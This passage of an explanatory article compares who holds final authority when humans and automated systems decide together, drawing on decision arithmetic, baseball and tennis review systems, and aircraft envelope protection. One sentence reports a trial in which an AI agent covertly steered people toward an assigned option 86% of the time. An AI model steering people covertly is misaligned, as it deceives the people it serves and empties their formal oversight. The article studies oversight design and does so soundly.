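# Who should have the final say when humans and machines decide together

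## Who decides first, who checks, and who has the last word

In human–machine decision-making, a person and an automated system both judge the same case, and some rule settles which judgment takes effect. The machine can be as simple as a warning circuit or as complex as an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. Such arrangements are now common. Software flags a risky prescription that a doctor has just written, a caseworker signs off a benefit claim that a program has scored, and a baseball player can appeal an umpire's call to a set of tracking cameras.

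In the early 1950s, engineers treated the subject as a problem of dividing work. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what people did better (improvising, perceiving patterns, exercising judgment) and what machines did better (reacting fast, repeating a task without variation). Engineers call it the Fitts list, after its editor. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reports the complaint that the list encourages engineers to look for places to replace people with machines. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that the division is static, whereas a person who is better at a task when fresh may be worse at it after a long shift. The list also provides no rule for what should happen when a person and a machine do the same task and reach different answers.

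### Four designs

Whether a human is "in control" depends on whose decision takes effect if nobody steps in and whose prevails if the human and the machine disagree. People often treat these two questions as one.

The *first decider* is the party whose decision takes effect unless someone intervenes. The *checker* examines that decision and may object. *Final authority* is the power to settle the outcome when human and machine disagree. An *override* replaces one party's decision with the other's. In an *advisory check*, the checker can warn or object but not change the decision, so the first decider keeps final authority. In a *binding check*, the checker can block or reverse the decision and therefore has final authority.

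The "first" decider here is the party whose decision takes effect by default, regardless of who makes a recommendation first. A program may recommend a diagnosis before the doctor has looked at the scan, but if nothing happens until the doctor signs, the doctor is still the first decider and the program is an adviser.

| Design | Type of check | Who prevails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides, machine warns | Advisory | Human | A doctor prescribes steroids and software points out that the patient has diabetes |
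| Human decides, machine can overrule | Binding | Machine | A combat jet pulls up by itself when the pilot does not respond to a ground warning |
| Machine decides, human can overrule | Binding | Human | Robots pick goods in a warehouse while a safety operator watches a dashboard and can intervene |
| Machine decides, human can only advise or appeal | Advisory | Machine | A driverless taxi asks remote staff for advice and may reject it |

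The steroid example comes from *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), where the doctor is treating a knee injury. She may reply to the warning that the patient's acute pain matters more, or she may realize that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change the prescription. In either case, the software can do nothing more. The warehouse operator example comes from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), and Inagaki describes the jet.

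The fourth design is probably the least familiar, but companies already use it on public roads. Remote staff at the robotaxi company Waymo answer specific requests from the car, and the car's software may use or reject their suggestions, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The self-driving truck company Aurora says its truck also stays in control and acts on a specialist's suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. When a program rejects an applicant, an appeal is an advisory check if the applicant can only ask the same program to look again, but a binding one if it goes to an official who can reverse the program's decision. The binding version is the third design with a delay.

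The doctor and the warehouse operator both have the last word, so an official description of either arrangement could fairly say that a human has the final say. But their jobs have little in common, because the doctor works through every case while the operator sees only what shows up on a dashboard. Merging the two questions hides that difference.

### Levels of automation, gates and switches

The best-known attempt to rank such designs is in Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people steer underwater vehicles from a distance. Its *levels of automation* run from 1 to 10. In the simplified version that Inagaki prints, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves.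 At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts by itself, and the levels differ only in what it tells the human afterward, until at level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

Cummings reads the scale as mainly about who has the authority to make the final decision. According to Inagaki, the human keeps final authority up to level 5 but may not from level 6 onward. At level 6 a person can still prevail by using a veto, but the machine acts if no veto arrives in time. Because the scale has only one dimension, it can't separate who can prevail from what happens by default.

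Baum and Laux, a philosopher of AI and a legal scholar, draw their own distinction at the same point, based on what would happen without the human. The human's role is *constitutive* if the process produces no decision unless the human contributes, and *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default but a human outside it can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. An approval requirement (level 5) is a gate and a veto window (level 6) is a switch, so moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of human involvement as well as the amount.

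Inagaki describes two modes of the Aegis naval combat system. In one, the weapon-delivery process runs automatically, but an operator has to press the fire button. In the other, the ship's defenses act without an operator because the time to react is too short. The fire button is a gate, and Baum and Laux also count a mandatory sign-off as one, however routine it has become. A supervisor who watches and deliberately does nothing is different, because the output would have been the same without them, although they might have changed a bad one.

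Humans who correct a system also differ in when they act. Some watch it live, and only they can stop or change an individual decision before it reaches the person it affects. Others read the logs each week and adjust the system, or set limits before it starts running. For an automatic braking system that acts faster than anyone can react, setting limits beforehand may be the only option.

Much of the literature uses the phrase "human in the loop" for these ideas, but writers mean different things by it. Baum and Laux reserve it for cases where nothing happens without the human. Natarajan and colleagues use it for systems in which the AI makes the decision and people supply corrections, which is close to the opposite. *First decider* and *final authority* are clearer terms because each refers to only one thing.

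### The arithmetic of disagreement

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on who has the last word. Suppose a person and a machine each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The person errs in 100 and the machine in 50. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Then both are wrong in 5 cases, only the person is wrong in 95, and only the machine is wrong in 45, so they disagree in 140.

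The 5 cases are *shared errors*, which the human and the machine both get wrong. Because they give the same wrong answer, neither can catch the other's mistake, and no rule about who has the last word applies.

Now give the person the last word. The machine objects in all 140 disagreements, correctly in 95 and mistakenly in 45. Let *a* be the fraction of correct objections that the person accepts and *b* the fraction of mistaken ones. The number of errors that remain is

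5 + 95(1 − *a*) + 45*b*

The middle term counts good objections that the person rejected, and the last term counts right answers that the person gave up. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, the total is 5 + 38 + 9 = 52 errors. That is about half as many as the person would make alone, but slightly more than the 50 the machine makes alone.

A person who can't tell good objections from bad ones will accept both at the same rate, so the formula simplifies to 100 − 50*a*. Ignoring every objection gives 100 errors, accepting each one on a coin toss gives 75, and accepting them all gives 50, which only matches the machine. To make fewer errors than the machine, the person has to tell good objections from bad fairly well. If they accept 20% of the bad ones (*b* = 0.2), they have to accept more than about 62% of the good ones (*a* > 0.62).

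In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) wrote the same sum in terms of accuracy and then measured the two fractions. They pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as spotting skin cancer, deepfakes and false headlines. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment, the person switched 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates would leave about 77 errors in the example above. The datasets had different error rates from the example, so 77 is an illustration, not a prediction for any given clinic or office. Still, the measured rates suggest that *a* = 0.6 was a generous assumption.

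Discussion of the last word often focuses on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), tells overseers to watch for a tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Automation bias appears in the formula as a high *b*, but the people in these datasets mostly had the other problem, a low *a*. In a task on fake hotel reviews, the software was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, barely better than guessing. According to Berger and colleagues' analysis, people could have improved considerably just by taking more of the software's advice.

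Suppose the person resolves disagreements much better, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1. The errors fall to 5 + 9.5 + 4.5 = 19, far fewer than either party makes alone. A second person could achieve the same result by breaking ties without seeing either answer, if they were as accurate as the first person and made independent mistakes. They would get 14 of the 140 disagreements wrong, and the 5 shared errors would remain. Berger and colleagues tested this procedure by recombining the human answers in their datasets. It did better than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The real tie-breakers were also well short of 90% accurate. They backed the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. People and the AI tended to make mistakes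 on the same cases.

So the example's assumption that the errors are independent most needs relaxing. Suppose the error totals stay at 100 and 50, but 30 of the errors coincide.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 880 |
| Only the person wrong | 95 | 70 |
| Only the machine wrong | 45 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 30 |
| Errors left with *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 | 19 | 39 |

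The total doubles to 39, although neither party has become less accurate and the person handles objections as well as before. Even if the person handled every objection perfectly, the total would only fall to 30. A buyer therefore can't predict how well the pair will do from their separate accuracies alone, because the result also depends on which cases each gets wrong.

If the machine has the last word instead, the person raises the objections, correctly in 45 cases and mistakenly in 95. If the machine accepts 90% of the correct objections and 10% of the mistaken ones, there are again 5 + 4.5 + 9.5 = 19 errors. The total is the same because 90% of the disagreements in each group are resolved correctly whichever party has the last word. Swapping the roles leaves the total unchanged as long as each group's share stays the same, but equal acceptance rates don't guarantee that. If each party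 would accept 60% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones, there would be 42 errors with the machine having the last word and 52 with the person having it.

### What the title does change

In practice, the two arrangements don't resolve disagreements equally well. Who has final authority affects how hard people work, what they notice and what happens when someone is missing, and these effects change the numbers that were held fixed in the example.

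The most direct route is through effort, because a person has less reason to think hard about a case that the machine will decide anyway. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) notes that in some economic models, an employer may for this reason resist delegating to an AI that is more accurate. If the person in the example put in less effort and erred in 200 cases instead of 100, the same good handling of disagreements (0.9 and 0.1) would leave 33 errors instead of 19.

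Having the final say does not guarantee effort either. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a benefits program whose public register entry gives caseworkers the final say. One participant pointed out that the entry could not show the pressures on caseworkers. They may be short of time, and they may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check if they depart from the program's recommendation, but not if they agree with it. Such a rule pushes both *a* and *b* toward 1. When both reach 1, the person with final authority makes exactly the machine's 50 errors, and their salary is an added cost. Baum and Laux make the same point about gates, arguing that someone who must click "approve" every time, and does so without judging, is a necessary step in the process but not a safeguard.

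Covert steering can have a similar effect. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which people formally made the choice, but 86% of the time they picked the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favor. The paper also suggests that companies relying on human sign-off could test it by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the staff override. That would come close to measuring *b* directly.

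Staying attentive is hardest for the person who watches the machine and steps in only to correct it. Cummings estimates that people can stay focused for around 20 to 30 minutes at most, and a watcher may wait far longer than that for anything to go wrong. The watcher also gets less practice than someone who decides every case, so their skill fades too.

Time pressure can determine which design to use. Inagaki reports that he and two colleagues ran a computer simulation of a nuclear power plant emergency, a ruptured steam generator tube, at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6, where the machine goes ahead unless the operator vetoes, finished the procedure fastest on average. Level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the operator, put the least mental load on the operator. Level 5, where the machine needs the operator's approval, was best on neither measure. The usual reason for requiring approval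 is to let the operator catch a wrong action, but the simulation did not test whether operators would do so.

The example also assumed that both parties judge all 1,000 cases. Organizations often can't afford that, and then the choice of who decides first determines *coverage*, the share of cases that get checked. If a human decides first, a person has to work through all 1,000 cases and the machine can cheaply check every one, which leaves 19 errors at the better rates. If the machine decides first, the organization may have a person review one case in five. If it picks those cases at random, about 44 errors remain, with 40 among the 800 unreviewed cases and about 4 among the 200 reviewed. Although a human has the last word in both arrangements, the second uses a fifth of the human labor and gets most of its accuracy from the machine.

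People who officially have the final say get blamed for bad decisions even when they lack the power to change them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can make people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. People who expect blame for overriding a machine, but not for going along with it, will presumably override it less often.

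The last thing to compare is the *fallback*, which is what happens when the checker is silent, absent, too slow or broken. Two of the arrangements each left 19 errors when every case was checked. If the human decides and the machine's warnings fail, errors rise back to 100, or higher if the human has come to treat silence as approval. If the machine decides and the human checker is absent, errors rise to 50. With a gate, nothing happens without the human, which is a good fallback for firing a missile and a terrible one for braking a car. A comparison that covers only days when both the human and the machine are working will miss these differences.

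### The case for each side

The argument for giving humans the final say starts with responsibility, because somebody has to answer for a decision that takes away a person's liberty, health or income, and a machine can't. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, add that people should set the goals of such systems and keep the power to reject or alter outputs wherever safety or social justice is at stake, since these are choices about values. A person may also notice when a case involves variables the designers didn't think to include. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) goes furthest, holding that no autonomous diagnostic system should produce a final, unreviewable clinical outcome, however well it performs.

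The argument for giving machines final authority is mostly about what should happen when the human and the machine disagree. If the machine is right more often, a person who overrides it without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones will add errors. Some decisions also leave a human no time to deliberate. The engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, observed that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for managing it, so a rule that waits for them to ask for help or approve it can fail when it matters most. Defenders of machine authority can accept that people should set the goals and answer for the results. But they deny that a human must therefore win every dispute, since people can exercise control beforehand by deciding what the machine may do and when it must stop.

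## Umpires and ball-tracking cameras in baseball and tennis

Sport offers the clearest comparison of human and machine authority, because leagues have tried both on the same task and cameras record where the ball went. When a doctor and a program disagree about a scan, it may take months to learn which was right, whereas in tennis it takes seconds. But the camera record is only nearly objective. Researchers treat the system's reading as the truth, so their data can't show its errors, and in baseball the league has to decide what the cameras should measure.

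A baseball pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher. If the batter doesn't swing, an umpire standing behind the catcher calls the pitch a *strike* if it passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate, and a *ball* if it missed. After three strikes, the batter is out. After four balls, the batter goes to first base, which is called a *walk*.

### How a challenge works

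In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB), North America's top league, began letting players appeal ball and strike calls to its Automated Ball-Strike system, or ABS. The umpire still calls every pitch. A batter, pitcher or catcher who disagrees taps their head within two or three seconds, and Dodger Blue's *Rob Manfred* notes that they must decide without help from the rest of the team in the dugout. The scoreboard then shows an animation of the pitch, based on readings from 12 cameras, and the call either stands or is overturned. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when it fails. After two failures, the team can't challenge again unless the game goes to extra innings, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026). Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025) reported that a challenge added about 14 seconds to a game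 in the 2025 preseason.

The umpire calls each pitch, and the call stands unless a player challenges it. If a player does, the camera reading is final.

In 2019, MLB began testing a system in which the machine called every pitch and the umpire announced each call after hearing it through an earpiece, but the league chose a challenge system instead. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans, and traced that choice partly to *framing*, the catcher's skill of drawing a borderline pitch back toward the zone so that the umpire sees a strike. Many people in baseball regard framing as an art, though outsiders might call it cheating, and it doesn't work on cameras. Challenges also add a new skill, since players have to judge almost instantly whether a call was wrong and whether it matters enough to contest. The league's commissioner,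 Rob Manfred, gave the simpler reason that the players strongly preferred challenges.

### Both versions in one league

In 2023, Triple-A, the level just below the major leagues, used the two versions on different days of the week. The machine called balls and strikes from Tuesday to Thursday, and umpires called them from Friday to Sunday, when players could challenge the calls. Baseball America's *Triple-A Pitch Data Shows Robo Ump Strike Zone Didn’t Work As Hoped* (2024) compared the results for that season and for the first part of 2024.

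| | 2023, machine | 2023, challenges | 2024, machine | 2024, challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes, as a share of pitches | 60.57% | 62.40% | 61.37% | 61.96% |
| Walk rate | 12.30% | 10.45% | 11.78% | 11.01% |
| Strikeout rate | 22.61% | 23.87% | 22.81% | 23.39% |
| Earned runs per nine innings | 5.18 | 4.73 | 5.21 | 4.86 |

In 2023 the walk rate was almost a fifth higher when the machine called every pitch, and pitchers gave up nearly half a run more per nine innings. The most likely cause is the size of the strike zone. Umpires call strikes on some pitches just off the edge of the plate, where pitchers aim, but the machine called those pitches balls. In the weekend games, a challenge would probably have overturned many of these strikes, but players didn't challenge most of them, so the umpires' larger zone remained. The table can't show whether umpires or cameras were more accurate,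 because the two sets of games used different definitions of a strike.

MLB kept adjusting its definition of the strike zone. In 2022 a zone 19 inches wide produced too many strikeouts, so for 2023 the league narrowed it to 17 inches, the width of the plate. For 2024 it raised the top edge, and the gap in walk rates shrank from 1.85 percentage points to 0.77.

MLB fitted its ball-tracking system to umpires' habits before giving it the power to correct them. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional box whose height depends on the batter's stance. A curveball that clips the front of that box as it drops is officially a strike, but umpires rarely call it one, and players complained when the machine did. According to Wang and colleagues, MLB asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes, then replaced the box with a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, partly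 to exclude those pitches. It also set the top and bottom of the zone at 53.5% and 27% of the batter's height, because the cameras couldn't measure stances reliably enough.

When MLB surveyed players and coaches in 2024, 54% preferred challenges, 38% umpires alone and only 8% full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%. *Farewell robo-umps?* (2024) cites a league memo in which 61% of Triple-A players and staff preferred challenges and 11% preferred full automation.

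Umpires, however, may prefer full automation to challenges. Manfred said they were "more receptive to using it on every pitch", because a challenge shows 48,000 people that the umpire was wrong, whereas under full automation nobody knows what the umpire would have called. If he is right, many umpires would rather give up their authority over every pitch than have a machine publicly correct a few of their calls. But Manfred, as commissioner, was describing the other side in a negotiation. Wang and colleagues could not establish what umpires as a group think, although executives told them that some did prefer full automation.

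### What the 54% reversal rate measures

In the first major-league season of the automated ball-strike (ABS) challenge system, players made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 per game, and won 5,686 (54%) of them, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

Players challenge only calls that they already suspect, so the reversal of about half of all challenges doesn't mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) counted about 355,000 reviewable calls over the season. Players challenged 3% of all reviewable calls, and the machine reversed 1.6% of them. An average game had about 146 such calls, with four challenges and two reversals.

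The umpires' true error rate is higher than 1.6%, because players leave some wrong calls unchallenged. Umpire Scorecards, a website that grades umpires, put individual accuracy in 2025 between 91% and 96%. An umpire who was right 94% of the time would miss about nine calls in an average game, and challenges would fix two or three of them. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025), a law-journal article that used earlier test data, estimated that challenges correct about a fifth of wrong calls. It argued that MLB can't meet its duty of fairness by relying on challenges when full automation is available.

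Players let wrong calls stand partly because they can't see the pitches well. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) looked at calls that were wrong by one to three inches when the team still had a challenge left. Depending on the distance, batters contested only about 19% to 30% of these calls, and the fielding side about 31% to 65%. Players' challenges followed what they could observe at the time much more closely than the pitch's exact position.

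They also hold back because a failed challenge has a price. Let *q* be the chance that the call is wrong, *G* the runs the team expects to gain from a reversal, and *L* the runs it expects to lose later from having one challenge fewer. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues show that a challenge is worth making when

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*

Equivalently, *q* must exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*). They compare two first-inning calls from 2026. Starling Marte took a called third strike with two runners on base, and a reversal would have been worth 0.782 runs. Nathaniel Lowe took a first-pitch strike with the bases empty, where a reversal was worth 0.032 runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a failed challenge loses the team 0.1 runs. Marte should then have challenged if he thought there was at least an 11% chance that the umpire was wrong, while Lowe needed to be about 76% sure. Lowe challenged and won, and Marte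 let the call stand.

Marte's pitch missed the zone by 2.43 inches, but Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate that a batter who perceived exactly that miss should have put the chance of a reversal at only 39%, because batters judge location poorly and most called strikes are correct. In their model, the typical error is 2.9 inches for batters and 1.8 inches for the fielding side, which would help explain why catchers win challenges more often.

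They then applied their rule to 983 games from the second half of the season. Players following it would have recovered an estimated 0.536 runs per game, compared with the 0.452 they did recover, by challenging more often and winning a smaller share of their challenges. A team with a high success rate may therefore be challenging too little, so the 54% is a poor measure of the players' judgment as well as the umpires'.

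### How officials change when a machine can overrule them

Besides reversing some calls, machine review might change the calls officials make, including on the many balls that nobody challenges, because officials know a machine may correct them in public. Measuring this effect requires records of how often officials erred before review existed, and such records are rare.

In professional tennis, line judges call balls in or out, and a chair umpire can overrule them. From March 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge these calls, which were then settled by a camera system called Hawk-Eye and shown on a screen in the stadium. Hawk-Eye had already been recording bounces at some tournaments where players could not yet challenge, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, could judge officials by the same standard with and without review.

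The researchers used 698 men's singles matches from 35 tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, 589 with review and 109 without. The Hawk-Eye records showed where each ball bounced but not what the officials called, so the researchers inferred the calls from what happened next. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the officials must have called it in. They used records of challenges to recover calls that Hawk-Eye had reversed, and checked their matching of the records against match videos.

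When calls could be reviewed, officials called more of the closest balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 millimeters outside the line, less than a third of a ball's width, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 millimeters inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. These figures are adjusted for ball speed, score, tournament and other features of the matches.

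Almog and colleagues attribute the shift to what happens after a reversal. If officials call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the player who hit it ordinarily loses the point. A mistaken "out" call is harder to correct because it stops the rally. The chair umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and then award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision. Officials who want to avoid such a dispute have a reason to call doubtful balls in.

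Calls within a match fit this account. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, officials became more likely to call later close balls in. After it reversed an "in" call, they became more likely to call them out, though apparently by a smaller amount. Officials also changed their calls more after reversals than after challenges that confirmed the original call, so the attention that comes with any review doesn't seem to explain all of the change.

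The evidence is limited, partly because only seven of the tournaments had no review, and nearly all of those came earlier. Neither the 8.6-point rise nor the 4.1-point fall is clearly distinguishable from zero on its own. The contrast between the two sides of the line is stronger, with errors just outside rising by 14.5 points relative to errors in the first 40 millimeters inside (95% range about 2 to 26 points). When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without review, the contrast fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

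The study can't rule out a simpler explanation. Officials may have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many balls out and adjusted, without fearing a contentious reversal. Before review, they made 8.28 mistaken "out" calls and 5.61 mistaken "in" calls per 100 balls within 100 millimeters of the line. With review, the two rates were almost equal, at 6.27 and 6.19.

It's much less clear whether officials became more accurate overall. Within 100 millimeters of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points from around 14%, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true change could be zero. An earlier version of the study put more weight on this result, and Lee and colleagues, citing the 2024 version, describe it as finding that review reduced overall errors on close calls. The main finding of the November 2026 version is instead the shift between types of error. It reports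 a possible improvement on ordinary shots (2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2) and none on serves, which are much faster. On serves within 20 millimeters of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

Almog and colleagues found no sign in the overall error rate that officials took less care when they expected a machine to catch their mistakes, which is a common worry. Fear of public embarrassment may have kept the officials careful. If so, the result might not apply to an office where software quietly fixes errors.

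### What review is worth

A tournament deciding whether to buy Hawk-Eye might count how many of its officials' current mistakes the system would correct. Almog and colleagues did this calculation, then repeated it using the mistakes officials made after review was introduced.

| Per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line | No review | Review, if officials' calls had stayed the same | Review, with officials' actual calls |
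|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls at first | 5.61 | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Mistaken "out" calls at first | 8.28 | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes that review corrects | 0 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| Mistakes that remain | 13.89 | 10.20 | 9.02 |

Review fixed only about a quarter of the mistakes because players challenged so few calls. But mistakes fell by 4.86 per 100 close balls in total, more than the 3.68 the simple calculation predicts. If all mistakes are equally harmful and corrections are free, the larger drop justifies spending about 32% more on the system than that calculation would.

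At the time, Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week. The researchers assume 625 close balls per court per week, which works out to $80 per ball. The system then pays for itself if a mistake costs the tournament at least $2,174 by the simple calculation, or $1,645 when the calculation includes the officials' response.

The result depends on the relative cost of each kind of mistake. If a mistaken "in" call is ten times as costly as a mistaken "out" call, review looks worse when the officials' response is included, because officials made more of the costlier mistakes. The break-even cost of a mistaken "out" call rises from $386 to $435. A tournament that put the losses at $400 for a mistaken "out" call and $4,000 for a mistaken "in" call would therefore buy the system if it ignored the officials' response and reject it if it included the response. Including the response makes review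 look better when a mistaken "in" call is less than about four times as costly as a mistaken "out" call.

A corrected mistake may still do some harm, since replaying a point doesn't restore the rally that the official interrupted. If it does as much harm as an uncorrected one, the simple calculation gives review no value. The fuller calculation still gives it some, because officials made fewer mistakes to begin with. But that value depends on the raw counts in the table, and the fall in overall errors they show might be zero after adjustment, so the dollar figures are less persuasive than the method.

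### Baseball umpires under review

Baseball umpires' calls also changed after challenges were introduced. Lee and colleagues analyzed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to August 2026. For each edge of the strike zone, they estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes and how sharply they switched. These measures are distinct because an umpire can move the boundary without getting better at telling balls from strikes on close pitches.

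In 2026 the edge of the strike zone that umpires called moved inward, toward the machine's zone, by more than the trend of earlier seasons predicted. How abruptly their calls changed from strike to ball at that edge stayed on trend. For the most common type of fastball, umpires called strikes on 41.9% of pitches that were outside the zone by three inches or less between 2015 and 2025, and on 25.0% in 2026. The rate of the opposite mistake, calling a ball on a pitch inside the zone and within three inches of its edge, barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.4%. For changeups, a slower pitch, that rate rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. As in tennis, the clearest change was in the type of mistake officials made.

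Review may not be the only cause. MLB changed its official definition of the zone in the same season, and all umpires came under review at once, which left no comparison group. After a player successfully challenged a ball call, the umpire's boundary near that edge moved outward for the rest of the game, but Lee and colleagues did not detect this shift at the start of the umpire's next game. The effect after a reversed strike was weaker and not statistically significant.

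Umpires may also respond to who is likely to challenge them. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Michopoulos and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught*, as evidence that uneven pressure from challenges can shift an umpire's threshold during a game. Before 2026, umpires tended to give batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone to defend than other batters, but the gap narrowed in 2026. The University of Michigan's *Batter Up, Bias Down* (2026) reports that favoritism toward star hitters also fell in South Korea, where a machine calls every pitch.

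### When the machine calls everything

South Korea's top league, the KBO, adopted full automation in 2024. The umpire hears the machine's call through an earpiece and announces it. A game that April showed that the person who announces a decision can still change it. Bulley (2024), in *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic*, describes how the system registered a strike but the umpire announced a ball. The coaches could check the machine's calls on a tablet, but slow stadium Wi-Fi delayed them by 20 seconds to a minute. By the time the manager came out to protest, the pitcher had thrown three more pitches. The rules required an objection before the next pitch, so the wrong call stood.

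A broadcast microphone then caught the crew chief telling the umpire to claim that he heard "ball" in his earpiece. The league suspended three umpires and gave an official at each game the power to step in when a call caused confusion. The Korea Times' *KBO gives clubs in-ear devices* (2024) reported that the league also supplied all ten clubs with devices that relay the calls in real time. The machine officially had authority over every pitch, but the umpire's announcement stood on this one because the check on the announcement was too slow.

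Full automation also deprives umpires of practice. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, followed umpires who worked with automated calls in the minor leagues and later moved to games without them, and compared them with umpires who never had the machine, across more than 62,000 games from 2017 to 2023. Their accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points with the machine, but after they moved it fell to 2.0 points below where it had started, a drop about as large as the gap between a median umpire and one near the bottom of the profession.

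After a full season with the machine, umpires were 3.6 points less accurate in their first game without it and still 1.0 point less accurate at the end of that season. The most skilled umpires lost the most, at 4.7 points. Idleness alone doesn't seem to explain the loss, because after the pandemic canceled the 2020 minor-league season, minor-league umpires lost only about 0.8 points in their first month back, compared with major-league umpires who had worked a shortened season. Cho suggests that having the machine may have weakened umpires' incentive to practice.

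Challenges should do less damage to umpires' skill, since umpires still judge every pitch. Their calls stayed about as accurate in 2026, which is consistent with that, but one season is too short to rule out a slower decline.

An umpire's skill matters most when the machine stops working, as it did at Wimbledon in July 2025. The tournament had just replaced its line judges with automatic Hawk-Eye calls. During a fourth-round match on Centre Court between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, someone switched the system off by mistake, and three points were played before anyone noticed. According to the Associated Press's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025), Pavlyuchenkova was one point from a 5–4 lead in the first set when Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed out, but no call came. The chair umpire stopped play and had the point replayed. Kartal won the game,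 though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

The failure was hard to notice because the tennis system is silent when a ball lands in, just as it is when it's off. The fallback depended on a review official and a Hawk-Eye official warning the chair umpire, and neither did. Baseball's challenge system is less exposed to this problem. If the cameras fail, the umpire has already made a call, and players who ask for a review will find out at once that they can't have one.

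The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said the chair umpire could have made the call at Wimbledon, and she assumed he had not seen the ball properly. Pavlyuchenkova said the umpire told her afterward that he thought the ball was out. So the umpire had the authority to decide and apparently the right answer, but watching the line was no longer his job. In a commentary posted by Armstrong (2025), the management professor Feng Li called the arrangement brittle. Wimbledon had kept about 80 former line judges on its courts as assistants, but had given them no power to make calls.

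## Pilots and automatic flight protection

Unlike the chair umpire at Wimbledon, who could stop play and have the point replayed, a pilot whose airliner is about to stall has seconds to act and no second try. Aircraft makers therefore decide years beforehand whether the pilot or the machine will have the final say.

On a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's stick sends a signal to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Designers can therefore program limits on what the pilot may command. The *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and forces in which an aircraft stays controllable and intact, and *envelope protection* is software that helps keep it inside that range. One limit concerns the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing *stalls*, or loses lift. Another limit concerns the *load factor*,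 measured in *g*. At 2.5 g, the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's normal weight.

### Hard and soft limits

Airbus has built *hard limits*, which are binding on the pilot, into its fly-by-wire airliners since the A320 entered service in 1988. In normal operation the pilot can't stall the aircraft, bank it too steeply or pull more than 2.5 g. Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 has *soft limits*, which are advisory. As the pilot nears one, warnings go off and the control column gets heavier, but a pilot who keeps pulling can exceed the limit (Evans, 1999, *Safety in Avionics*).

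The difference is partly technical. A conventional airplane tends to return to a set speed when the pilot lets go of the controls. Airbus's software holds the flight path instead, so the speed can drift. According to *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* (Niedermeier and Lambregts), Airbus needed envelope protection to satisfy regulators that this was equally safe. Boeing kept the older behavior. Soft limits also depend on heavy control forces, which may not work well on a small sidestick like Airbus's. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) cites unpublished research to that effect and suggests that Airbus may have had no choice but to use hard limits.

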